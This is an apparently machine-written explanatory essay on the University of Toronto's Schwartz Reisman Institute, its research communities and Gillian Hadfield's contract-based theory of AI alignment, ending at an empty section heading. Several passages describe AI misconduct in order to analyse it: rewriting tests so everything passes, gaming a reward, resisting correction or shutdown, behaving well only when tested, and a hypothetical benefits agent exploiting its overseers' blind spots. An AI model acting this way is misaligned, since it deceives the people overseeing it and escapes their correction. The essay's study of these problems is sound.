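# The Schwartz Reisman Institute and its work on AI alignment, governance and ethics

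## The institute, its leaders and its two research communities

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is a research institute at the University of Toronto. Its members study how artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies affect people and institutions, and how law, engineering and policy might steer these technologies. The university founded SRI in 2019 with a gift from the Canadian business people Gerald Schwartz, of the investment company Onex, and Heather Reisman, founder of the bookseller Indigo. Most members are professors and graduate students from other parts of the university. They include lawyers, philosophers, political scientists and engineers, along with many computer scientists, some of whom also hold positions at the Vector Institute, an independent AI research institute that opened in Toronto in 2017.

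Two groups within SRI worry about AI for different reasons. Some members study the harm that AI systems do in ordinary use, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy. Others study the chance that far more capable systems could escape human control. SRI has promised since its first years to bring scholars together across disciplines, but a lawyer and an engineer who work together may both belong to the same group. Collaboration across disciplines therefore does not show whether the two groups have done research together or have mostly run their own programmes.

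### Alignment, safety, ethics and governance

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. For example, if a programmer asks a coding assistant to get a program through its tests, the assistant could satisfy the instruction by rewriting the tests so that anything passes, even though the programmer wanted a program that works.

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. At SRI, the most important part concerns catastrophic risk: very large and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. A safety researcher might check whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Much of this work is on alignment, but not all of it, because a model that does exactly what a terrorist wants is aligned with the terrorist and still dangerous.

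AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. In a typical project, researchers would examine whether a bank's lending model rejects people from one neighbourhood more often than equally creditworthy people from another, and whether the people it rejects can find out why.

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that direct how AI is built and used, such as a law requiring developers to report serious accidents to a public agency. Researchers on risk and researchers on ethics would both find such an agency useful, so governance is where their interests are most likely to overlap.

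Even so, the two communities have often worked apart, partly because they have different origins. Interest in catastrophic risk developed among a fairly small circle of philosophers, computer scientists and donors who cared about the very long-term future, while AI ethics drew on civil rights law, sociology and the study of bias in software. The two communities tend to publish in different places and apply to different funders.

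The two communities also disagree about how much attention extinction risk deserves. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now, and that it makes AI companies' products look more powerful than they are. Many risk researchers answer that a society can repair a biased lending system but cannot recover from extinction, so even a modest probability of it justifies a lot of work. The dispute became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored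 the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power already under way.

SRI had not picked a side between the two communities. An appendix to its *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) lists fourteen comparable institutes around the world, including both the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute in New York, whose researchers are among the sharper critics of the industry's present conduct.

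### From the 2019 gift to the present leadership

Schwartz and Reisman gave the university C$100 million for a building and the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI). The building was to be a 750,000-square-foot complex for AI scientists, biomedical researchers and start-ups, with SRI eventually moving in as one of many occupants. In its 2021 plan, SRI called the gift historic but did not say how much of it was for the institute.

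A steering committee first met in 2019 to approve the appointment of Gillian Hadfield as director. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, then held professorships in the university's law faculty and business school, and she approached AI alignment through law and social norms. In March 2020 the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2020) announced a first team of research leads, the professors who set much of SRI's research direction. They included the computer security expert David Lie, the political scientist Peter Loewen, the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith and the philosopher Jennifer Nagel. The team met regularly for several months to explain to one another how each of them saw the problems of AI, and in what vocabulary, a step universities often skip when they announce interdisciplinary centres.

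Hadfield stepped down as director at the end of 2023. Kelly Lyons, a professor in the Faculty of Information and one of SRI's associate directors, became interim director on January 1, 2024. Hadfield at first kept the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society, a named professorship. She moved to Johns Hopkins University later in 2024. Lie became director that year, and two AI safety researchers, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, took up Schwartz Reisman Chairs.

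Lie presented AI safety as his priority. In a news item on his laboratory's website, headed "Advancing AI Safety as Director", he wrote that he looked forward to improving "our understanding and awareness of AI Safety" with the rest of the institute. He uses "safety" in a broader and more practical sense than preventing catastrophe. The main project he leads addresses safety across the whole pipeline. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research* page, weaknesses that enter with the data persist through training and deployment, and a control at any single point will not catch them. The project therefore covers training with scarce data, robustness, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) and compliance, and it treats fairness as one engineering property among several. In an SRI document from Lie's time, "AI safety" could refer to making a lending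 model secure and fair or to surviving superintelligence, so a reader has to check which sense is meant.

The institute's leadership has shifted considerably toward computing since 2022. When the Schwartz Reisman Institute appointed new research leads that year, it noted that Hadfield's three associate directors were Lisa Austin from law, Loewen from the university's school of global affairs, and McIlraith from computer science, so three of the four leaders came from outside computing. The institute's *Who We Are* page now lists Lie, McIlraith as associate director, Duvenaud, Grosse, Geoffrey Hinton as strategic advisor, and the executive director Monique Crichlow, who runs operations. All five academics come from computer science or electrical and computer engineering.

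Lie and McIlraith are computer scientists with a record of working with other disciplines. Lie has a cross-appointment in the law faculty and worked with Austin for years on privacy, consent and data sharing. McIlraith started the programme that puts ethics lessons into Toronto's computer science courses. Still, SRI now has no one trained as a legal scholar or social scientist in its senior academic posts, while under Hadfield it had several.

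### Who decides, and who pays

A Council of Deans, appointed by the university's president, has formal authority over the institute. The council chooses the director, approves the strategy and the budget, and meets twice a year. In 2020–21 it had twelve members: eight deans, from law, medicine, public health, management, information, social work, engineering, and arts and science; the heads of the university's two suburban campuses; the provost; and the vice-president for research. The fundraising vice-president attended as a guest. Such a council can keep one department from controlling an institute. But because its members have their own faculties to run and meet only twice a year, the director and the researchers choose the topics.

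Research leads form the next layer, and those appointed in 2022 had two-year terms. There are eight for 2025–26, six of them continuing. The two new leads are the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and the literary scholar Avery Slater. *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects* lists the subjects of the leads' projects as trust, creative teaching, AI agents, democratic fairness and relationships between humans and machines. SRI also has many faculty affiliates and fellows. Its research page puts the whole community at more than 180 researchers from over 65 faculties and departments and 28 disciplines. A version of that page from about April 2024 gave 120 faculty and graduates, 34 faculties and departments and 20 disciplines. The count grew by half in roughly two years, but it is a count of affiliations and includes both people who give SRI most of their working week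 and people who come to a seminar now and then.

Professors at SRI hold their posts in their departments. SRI visibly provides smaller and more flexible support through fellowships, staff, and opportunities to meet. The call for 2026 fellows on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* page offered graduate students a one-year stipend of $7,500, and fifteen students won places for 2026–27, which comes to about $112,500. Since 2020, SRI has awarded more than 100 such fellowships, worth over $1 million. It also runs a conference, several discussion groups, and a seminar series that has included more than 100 talks. In the 2021 plan, it committed to providing staff to look for collaborators in other disciplines and help build teams for grant applications.

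Larger sums come from elsewhere. Lie's pipeline project has $5.6 million over four years from Canada's main science funding council and the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *SRI Director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million*. Lie shares the money with 18 collaborators, five of them from SRI. The project's funding averages $1.4 million a year, compared with somewhat more than $1 million for all of SRI's graduate fellowships since 2020.

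The arrangement limits what any director can do. Nobody at SRI can instruct a philosopher and a machine learning researcher to write a paper together, and a young professor who spends two years on one may get little credit from a department that judges work by its own field's journals. But SRI can choose whom it invites, which students it funds and whom it appoints as research leads. In its early years, it encouraged joint work by making engagement across disciplines a central criterion for selecting fellows.

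### The two communities inside SRI

The people who work on catastrophic risk are most visible in the computer science department, around Duvenaud and Grosse. Since 2021 they have met roughly once a month in the Toronto AI Safety Discussion Group, where researchers from SRI, the Vector Institute and the department discuss topics such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), human oversight, and how to specify a goal without unwanted side effects.

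The ethics community is more scattered and is strongest among the research leads. Beth Coleman heads a working group on trust in AI, and the legal scholar Anna Su convenes another on human rights. A monthly privacy group and the Critical NLP Discussion Group, which discusses the unexamined habits of language technology research, meet separately from the safety group. Kaitlyn Regehr, who studies digital culture, joined as SRI's first Global Fellow to lead a public campaign about AI's effects on children and young people.

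A few members belong to both communities. Karina Vold, a philosopher and research lead, runs a laboratory whose projects include AI safety and alignment as well as algorithmic bias in Canada. McIlraith works on AI that is compatible with human aims and on ethics teaching. The safety discussion group also covers AI governance, and anyone can attend its meetings. Habit and location separate the two communities, and no rule keeps members of one out of the other's meetings. But a shared website that lists both kinds of group is weak evidence of any closer connection between them.

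### Two strategic plans

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) wrote its 2021–24 plan around two questions: how to keep AI from doing harm and keep it "aligned with human goals, ethics, and values", and how to stop existing law from blocking useful AI. Nearly all the examples concern ordinary uses of AI. SRI asked why fairness-informed algorithms are not a manufacturing requirement, as seatbelts are, and why a machine learning engineer needs no licence when a civil engineer does. The plan also covers facial recognition, misinformation on social media, automated decisions in government, and jobs. The recurring example for the second question is health data. SRI argued that privacy rules from an earlier period had hampered the analysis of patient records during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that agreements to share data could take months or years to negotiate.

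The institute's work was based on the view that industrial nation states had built their legal systems for mass manufacturing, and that those systems could not keep up with the speed and global reach of AI. This view led to four objectives: more interdisciplinary research, new fields of study, new forms of regulation, and AI for groups that the market neglects.

In 2021, the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) had a strategy that did not discuss catastrophe from AI, although some people there thought about it. The plan mentions neither extinction nor the loss of human control over AI, and the phrase "existential risk" appears only in the name of a Cambridge research centre, in the appendix of comparable institutes. The plan does use the word "alignment" substantively. SRI's first academic conference was to cover fairness in machine learning and cooperative AI, the study of how artificial agents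 can work together with each other and with people. When SRI announced the plan, it also invited readers to join the monthly AI safety group.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's vocabulary had begun to shift toward existential risk before Lie arrived. When it named Lyons interim director, around the turn of 2024, the institute linked Hadfield's latest fellowship to calls to regulate the most advanced models and to "concerns about how powerful AI systems might pose existential risks". ChatGPT had been public for a year by then, and the whole field was making the same shift, which Lie's arrival confirmed at the institute.

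For 2025–28, SRI lists safe AI systems first among its three themes, followed by data integrity and the social impacts of technology. The aims in its summary are interdisciplinary research, influence on policy and leadership in AI governance, all of which could have appeared in 2021. SRI expected then to extend its work to powerful biotechnologies in its second five years, but the new summary leaves them out and concentrates on advanced AI. The new themes are also subjects, with safety and social impacts listed separately, whereas the 2021 objectives were kinds of activity, and a project on either fairness or runaway systems could have served any of the first three. Naming safety as a theme gives risk researchers a recognised place at SRI, which they lacked before, but it could also make it easier for each community to keep to its own theme. Whether that happens depends on the projects, and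 on whether "safe AI systems" comes to mean catastrophic risk, Lie's secure pipelines, or some of each.

To help carry out the plan, SRI appointed a new Advisory Board in 2026 and set up its first Scientific Advisory Committee, with members from AI research, law, philosophy, public policy and industry. Both bodies are advisory, and the Council of Deans still controls the budget. The eight members listed on SRI's *Advisory Board* page for 2024–26 had backgrounds in computer science, education, technology business, public policy and philanthropy. They included Reisman, one of the two donors, Hinton, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the former European legislator Marietje Schaake. SRI's description of its advisers now includes philosophy and law, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes the two research communities will work together, though a philosopher may belong to either community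 or to neither.

Earlier boards give some reason for caution about inferring a research direction from a list of advisers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) recruited its first board, which had eleven members, to support the 2021–24 plan. They included Yoshua Bengio, who later became one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Tristan Harris, a campaigner against the harms of social media. None of the three was on the 2024–26 board. SRI thus had more of these prominent advisers when its strategy left out catastrophic risk than when it was turning towards safety.

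### Venue, agenda, authorship

The evidence on whether the two communities worked together can be sorted by three levels of collaboration. The lowest is a shared venue, where people from both communities speak at the same conference, draw on the same budget or appear on the same website. The next is a shared agenda, where they agree on a question and divide the work but publish separately. The highest is shared authorship, where they jointly write a paper, grant or proposal on a question that neither community could answer alone.

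A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A provincial office lets an AI agent draft decisions on disability benefits, which a clerk then signs. A safety researcher writes a paper on whether the agent drafts more carefully when it detects an audit, and an ethics researcher writes one on whether it rejects more claims from people with weak English. They present on the same afternoon at SRI, and both thank SRI for its support. Each paper would have been the same without the other, so these are parallel programmes with a shared venue.

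Now suppose that the two of them had talked before they started and agreed to study whether the clerks can catch the agent's wrongful rejections. They would have a shared agenda. They would ask the office for the same files, one would test the agent while the other interviewed clerks and claimants, and each would cite the other's results. If they went on to write one paper, it might find that the agent has learned which reasons for rejection clerks never reopen, and uses them mostly on claimants who are unlikely to appeal. That finding would need both authors, one to test what the agent has learned about its overseers and one who knows who appeals and what the law counts as a fair hearing.

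The scale needs to be used with care. SRI's 2021 measure of success was the number of publications and grants that were interdisciplinary by method or team make-up, and the gift agreement set a numerical target for co-authored papers. Austin and Lie's work on privacy would score well on such a measure because it combines law and computer security, but both parts study present-day harm. A paper by two computer scientists, one from each research community, would be joint work in the sense that matters here but might not count as interdisciplinary. People can also be listed as co-authors out of courtesy, and a loosely organised agenda sometimes changes more minds than a co-authored paper.

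Joint work between the two communities makes sense only for problems that involve both of their fields, such as who should oversee an AI agent and on whose behalf. Many questions about lending models need no theory of superintelligence, and specialists who keep to their own subject may do better work on it.

Hadfield, who set SRI's first direction, does not fit neatly into either research community. She is a legal scholar and economist who wrote about alignment, a problem that computer scientists had mostly framed as their own. She could apply the study of institutions to it, sometimes without a computer scientist as co-author.

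## Hadfield's theory of alignment as an incomplete contract

Most of Hadfield's work on alignment builds on a paper that predates SRI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argued that lawyers and economists had spent decades on a problem very like the one AI researchers were now working on. Hadfield wrote it with her son, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, and at OpenAI. They released it in April 2018, when she was a professor at the University of Southern California. *Gillian Hadfield appointed inaugural director of U of T's Schwartz Reisman Institute* (Vendeville, 2019) reported her move to SRI in July 2019.

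Hadfield met AI safety researchers through her son in 2016 and 2017, when most of them worried about a single superintelligence. She told Patel (2025), in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, that she thought they were reinventing much of economics. When a system misbehaved, people would say that its designers should have chosen better rewards. Economists once said, similarly, that bad contracts should have been written better, before they accepted that nobody can write a perfect one.

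### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the person who does it the agent. The two usually want somewhat different things. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation that could arise, so that the agent always did best by doing what the principal wanted. This is called a complete contingent contract, and people can rarely write one in practice.

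Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties surely did not mean that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, so the promise is incomplete even though it looks complete. They could add clauses on hurricanes and rot, but people cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, such as a strike that closes the port.

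Even an event the parties foresee may not be worth a clause. Drafting takes time and legal work, and a longer contract gives the parties more to dispute and a court more to get wrong. If a bridge has a one in ten thousand chance of closing, it is sensible to leave the closure out of the contract and settle the matter if it happens.

Other gaps remain however much the parties spend, because a court cannot enforce a term when nobody can verify whether the agent kept it. A garage can count the repairs a mechanic completes, but it cannot easily tell whether the mechanic was honest about which repairs the car needed. Paying per repair gives the mechanic a reason to mislead customers.

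Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. Parties may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or may leave a question to a judge who will have better information. One side may also keep quiet about a possible event because mentioning it would reveal something useful to the other. Economists therefore treat gaps as normal and ask how to write the best incomplete contract.

### From contracts to reward functions

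In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward function, a rule that assigns a score to each action in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the designer as the principal, the AI system as the agent and the reward function as the contract. They consider the system misaligned when the reward function differs from the values of the designer, the users and everyone else the system affects.

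Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game and did not foresee that it would circle around the targets that gave points and never finish the race. Engineers also leave out some rare cases because they decide that covering them is not worth the work. They do not know how to reward some other kinds of conduct. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without a crash, but it is much harder to score how well it makes room for other drivers. A designer who releases a system now and plans to improve its rewards later is like a contracting party who plans to renegotiate, but also faces the risk of harm from what the system does in the meantime.

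Unlike a human agent, who has wishes of their own, an AI system in principle has only the goal its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest still appears as soon as the stated reward and the true goal diverge, because the system then scores well at people's expense. They call such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system could also manipulate people, resist changes to its reward or evade shutdown.

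Their lessons for strongly strategic systems are more speculative. An employee with a good contract will want compensation for accepting a new one, and designers might have to "buy out" a powerful system in the same way before it accepts a corrected reward. The first reward would then partly determine how hard later corrections are. They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human help might reveal how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned system loses more when a human overrules it. But a clever system could ask only when it expected the human to agree.

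The framework covers the concerns of both research communities that later met at SRI, one working on AI risk and the other on AI ethics. Under it, a hiring algorithm that discriminates by race is misaligned because people want it to select on ability. A system that resists being switched off is also misaligned. The paper also discusses Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer might reward such a system for the company's wider results as well as for its tags, since such an insult harms the company's standing with users, advertisers and employees. So a theory that could have united work on risk and ethics existed before the institute did. This does not show that the two communities had already worked together, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield both belonged to the same Berkeley centre for AI alignment research.

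### Paying only for what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a principal can measure only part of an agent's job, rewarding that part can draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better with a fixed salary.

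An illustration, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows the size of the problem. A mover divides effort between carrying boxes, e₁, which the employer can count, and taking care of the surroundings, e₂, which the employer cannot. Each unit of either is worth 1 to the employer. The mover's cost is

½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂

The last term means that more of one kind of effort makes the other harder, as when careful walking slows the carrying. The best outcome comes where one more unit of each kind of effort costs exactly the 1 that it is worth:

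e₁ + ½e₂ = 1 and e₂ + ½e₁ = 1

Both efforts are then 2/3. The work is worth 4/3 and costs 2/3, which leaves a surplus of 0.67.

Now the employer pays 1 per unit of e₁ and nothing for e₂. Care takes effort and earns the mover nothing, so e₂ falls to 0. The mover carries boxes until one more unit costs 1, at e₁ = 1. The work is worth 1 and costs ½, so the surplus is 0.50. The employer gets more boxes than in the best outcome but no care, and the surplus is a quarter smaller.

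Changing the rate for boxes does not help if nothing rewards care. But suppose the mover's reputation rewards care at ½ per unit. At full pay for boxes, the mover still takes no care. If the employer cuts the rate to ¾, the mover chooses e₁ = 2/3 and e₂ = 1/6, and the surplus rises to 0.54. Weakening the incentive on the measured task improves the result because the weak incentive on the unmeasured task can then have an effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of self-driving cars may likewise have to reward speed less than they could, so that an unreliable reward for courtesy has some effect.

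If the mover gains a full 1 in reputation for each unit of care, they choose 2/3 for both boxes and care, even at full pay for boxes. The employer then gets the best outcome, although the contract still doesn't mention care.

### The vase and the implied term

The paper's central example, which Dario Amodei and other AI researchers introduced in 2016, works the same way. A robot learns to move boxes across an empty room and is rewarded for each box. When its owners put it to work, a vase of water stands on the path it has learned. The reward function has no penalty for breaking a vase, so the robot knocks it over.

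Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then imagine a human mover with the same contract, which pays her per box and has no clause about vases. She walks around the vase because, if she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, people would criticise her, and she would probably feel guilty. Her contract therefore contains an implied term about vases. Courts supply some implied terms, and custom and the expected disapproval of others supply the rest.

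Both sides know this when they make the agreement, which is why they accept so many gaps in it. The employer can rely on the mover to work out that she should not break things. The mover can rely on a neutral judge not to fault her for an unfinished job if the employer locked her out.

A designer might instead give the robot a general rule, such as to disturb the room as little as possible, but it is easy to find cases where that rule fails. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the vase may matter again. A human mover would judge each case by what her community would condemn.

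### Normative competence and normative infrastructure

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers will always leave gaps in a reward function, and that people manage similar gaps in contracts by consulting rules outside the contract. For an AI system to do the same, it must be able to read a community's rules, and the community must have rules in a form it can read. They present this as a conjecture, which seems the right label, because how people cope with incomplete agreements does not strictly imply that machines could cope in no other way.

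Hadfield later called the ability normative competence. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give the fullest account of it in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A normatively competent system can detect that others are punishing it, work out which of its actions they object to, and change what it does. It needs this ability when it acts, because a list of rules from its training will go out of date and will not cover every case.

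The system would read a community's normative infrastructure. Hadfield's account of this infrastructure comes from her work with the political scientist Barry Weingast. A community has to classify behaviour as acceptable or not, and its members have to enforce the classification, mostly by criticising or avoiding people who break the rules. They must all punish roughly the same things, so they need a common source of rulings. A small band can settle questions by talking, while larger societies have used elders, councils, courts and parliaments. Hadfield gave Patel the example of a community that condemns people who sit under a tree while others work. One day a bow maker sits down to supervise apprentices, and somebody has to decide whether that is laziness or a new kind of work.

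The 2026 paper adds that norms and laws have gaps too. Its main example is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. An elected official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier has won a small claims judgment against the retailer and wants that money before the next delivery. An agent that had learned every law and custom would still not know exactly what its community expects here. In the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, the three authors propose Model Specification Institutions to answer such questions. Citizens, experts or jurors would write standards, produce example rulings and answer agents' queries as they arose. These people would be chosen by democratic procedures, whereas in current schemes AI developers choose whom to consult. A retailers' trade association could set up such an institution to commit its members'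 agents to ignore political pressure.

A jury could not rule on every query from millions of agents, so the authors would have a model predict the jury's answer and check it regularly against real cases. That seems workable for routine purchases, but the prediction would be another measure that can diverge from what people want. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) makes a related case for registering AI models and agents.

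### The theory in SRI's first agenda

Hadfield brought this programme with her to Toronto. She gave the first talk in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's weekly seminar series, on why a science of AI needs a science of normativity, and the 2018 paper headed the reading list. According to SRI's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, she told the seminar in September 2020 that alignment was "really a motivator for what we're trying to build", although not the only one. The article introduces alignment to SRI's public partly through a standard AI ethics example of the harm AI tools do, an algorithm in Florida that wrongly rated African-American defendants as high risk at almost twice the rate for white defendants.

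The Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2021 strategic plan calls for new forms of regulation, which fits Hadfield's view that society needs better infrastructure as well as better machines. The institute also announced a postdoctoral fellowship on human normative systems for people with a computational PhD. Still, the theory was the director's own programme, and much of the plan, such as the parts on health data, did not depend on it.

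Other researchers have taken up these ideas. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates the comparison between contracts and rewards, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists normatively competent agents as one of five applications of its approach.

### Norms or individual preferences

Many alignment methods start from individuals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what a person wants from what they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and the model is trained to favour the ones they prefer. Hadfield-Menell had worked on related methods, including a model of when a robot will let a person switch it off if it is unsure what that person wants.

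Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard learning a community's norms as a separate research programme. A preference belongs to one person, while a norm is a pattern of conduct that a group maintains. The difference matters most for people outside the transaction. If several shop owners let AI agents set their prices, and the agents learn to keep prices high together, every owner gets what they wanted but customers pay more. Hadfield told Patel that she had heard Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, define alignment as doing what the designer or owner intended. She thought this very narrow, since it leaves out the rules that make markets and societies work.

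The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that there is no fully satisfactory way to add up the preferences of everyone concerned from individual rankings alone, so somebody has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue. Hadfield also doubts that preferences come first. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, she argued that shared judgments shape what each person thinks and wants. The mover may well prefer to walk around the vase, but largely because of how others would react. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," Hadfield told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. An equilibrium here is a pattern that lasts because each person's conduct makes sense given what the others do.

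The two approaches are probably closer than this suggests. Someone who marks down a chatbot's rude answer is applying a norm, so preference data already contain a good deal of information about norms. Many norms also leave the choice to the individual. If a community lets people read what they like, an AI assistant choosing a novel for someone still has to learn that reader's taste. Reading norms directly has the clearest advantage when norms change quickly. Hadfield pointed out in her 2020 seminar that wearing a mask in the street would have broken an unwritten rule a year earlier. A system relying on preferences learned in 2019 would have given bad advice about masks in 2020.

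### Whether a machine would care about sanctions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that outside penalties, such as the human mover's risk of losing her job, are hard to transfer to machines. They suggest copying people's internal penalties instead. People feel guilt and shame when they break a rule, or even imagine breaking one, and very young children will criticise someone who breaks the rules of a game they have only just learned. A designer could likewise attach a loss to any action that the system predicts the community would condemn.

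The designer would have to specify this loss like any other reward, and could get it wrong. A system can reduce the condemnation it expects by behaving well, but also by choosing harms that nobody will notice. The 2026 paper contains a partial answer, drawn from Adam Smith. Smith thought that a moral person imagines a fair and well-informed observer, the impartial spectator, and tries not to deserve blame even when nobody would find out. If a system judged its actions by that observer's verdict, it would gain nothing by hiding them. But the paper is a research agenda and does not report training such a system.

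Patel, a machine learning researcher, asked Hadfield why AI should copy human arrangements, and whether she could show that alignment is impossible without them. She offered no proof, but answered that normative order is useful to any agents who need one another. If a third party is causing trouble for two traders, they can deter it only by boycotting it together, which requires them to agree on what counts as trouble. AI agents that gained from trade and specialisation would have the same reason to keep rules, and she expects even a society made up only of AI agents to invent some.

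She also told Patel that if the world is heading for a single superintelligence, "we're cooked", because such a system would have no reason to respond to humans. This is a large concession, since it means her theory doesn't cover the case that first worried the AI safety researchers she met. She thinks people would probably be all right if AI systems needed either humans or other AI systems. This seems too hopeful, because AI systems that needed only each other could maintain a very stable set of rules that gave people no protection.

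### Unjust norms and divided communities

In much of the American South in 1950, norms about race were clear and harshly enforced. A normatively competent booking agent there would have turned Black guests away from white hotels. Hadfield does not present her theory as an account of what is right. She told Patel that morality is a classification scheme that people coordinate on. A theory of that kind can explain why segregation lasted, but condemning it requires another argument.

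The 2026 paper takes a moral position. Hadfield and her co-authors want AI agents to support democratic orders specifically, where institutions respect the equal worth of all and the people can change those institutions. They note that the law now requires businesses to serve customers of every race, but did not always do so. An agent that follows the current ruling would change its conduct when the ruling changed. They also want an agent to distinguish an accidental breach of a norm from a user's deliberate breach to contest it, which leaves some room for protest.

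The reply is reasonable, but it does not remove the worry about how norms change. Segregation ended partly because many people broke its rules before the law changed. If AI agents handled most bookings and purchases and followed every current rule, a community would see fewer of the small breaches that show a norm has lost support.

The authors also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. They fear that people would otherwise have less reason to obey the law once machines replaced their human trading partners. In one of their test cases, many people on social media accuse a supplier of not paying its taxes. If the accusation is false and thousands of purchasing agents drop the supplier that afternoon, it could go out of business before any court has looked at the evidence. It would be safer to build the proposed institutions before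 asking agents to punish anyone, because the institutions could tell agents to wait for a court.

Members of a community also disagree with each other. The philosopher Gabriel (2020) started from this fact in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* and concluded that alignment needs principles that treat people fairly and that most people can support. Gabriel also distinguished between aligning AI with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A community's norms would be another candidate for that list.

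Hadfield and her co-authors rely mainly on jurisdiction to decide which community's norms an AI agent should follow. In the United States, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but higher law forbids it to abuse children. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper applies similar reasoning to a supplier whose salesperson emails negative remarks about a racial group. One community might want the retailer's agent to avoid that supplier, while another might hold that a salesperson's opinions should not affect a purchasing decision. The agent should follow the community that has authority over the purchase. This works fairly well in a country with functioning courts, but it is less helpful when the retailer and the supplier are in different countries that both claim that authority. Such cases would still require something like Gabriel's fair principles.

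### Predicting norms without following them

Like a con artist who reads other people's expectations well, an AI system could learn exactly what a community punishes and use that knowledge to avoid getting caught. The 2026 paper therefore separates normative competence from normative compliance and defines each mathematically.

Competence concerns the results an agent achieves when it enters a community without knowing its rules or punishments. The agent is competent to within a margin ε if, across a range of possible communities, it falls short of an agent that knew the rules from the start by at most ε. Some shortfall may be unavoidable, since the only way to discover a rule may be to break it. Compliance concerns the agent's conduct and is measured by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions, whether or not anyone punishes them, that the agent takes beyond those of an agent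 that keeps to the community's established pattern. Later actions count for less.

Suppose a supplier offers the purchasing agent a bribe worth 10, the penalty is 1,000, and the chance of detection is one in a thousand. The expected penalty is 1, so an agent that is merely competent takes the bribe, which still raises its sanction regret.

The distinction is useful, and the authors say plainly that competence alone is not enough. But to calculate sanction regret, an evaluator has to know about the violations everybody else missed. That is possible in a laboratory where the evaluator wrote the rules, but much harder in a real market. A system might also comply only when it detects that it is being tested. The theory of normative competence does not solve the problem AI safety researchers already had, which is getting a capable system to comply when nobody is watching.

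Current models may not be competent in the first place. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-authored, tested whether language models can pick up a rule from other agents' behaviour. A small model joined two other agents who shared a hidden rule, and answered difficult exam questions alongside them. The 48 rules were deliberately pointless, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that no model could know them from training. If the newcomer broke the rule, the others refused to help it by sharing their reasoning.

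The newcomer could not learn the rules from a record of the last ten debates alone, even when the researchers used a stronger model. It did much better with an extra component that analyzed the other agents and edited the newcomer's answers. But when the other agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied the habits along with the rule. Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by capping answers at 200 words and giving the other agents habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models mostly kept copying, and their accuracy and rule-following fell steeply.

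The authors conclude that the models imitate well but cannot tell which behaviour a community enforces, and that larger models or better prompts alone will not fix this. The first conclusion fits the results, but the second is less secure because the newcomer was a small model and the rules were mostly about wording and format, without the moral content that models absorb in training. The authors also warn that a model that learned to adopt a group's conventions could use that skill to deceive and manipulate.

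## Experiments on how artificial agents learn and enforce rules

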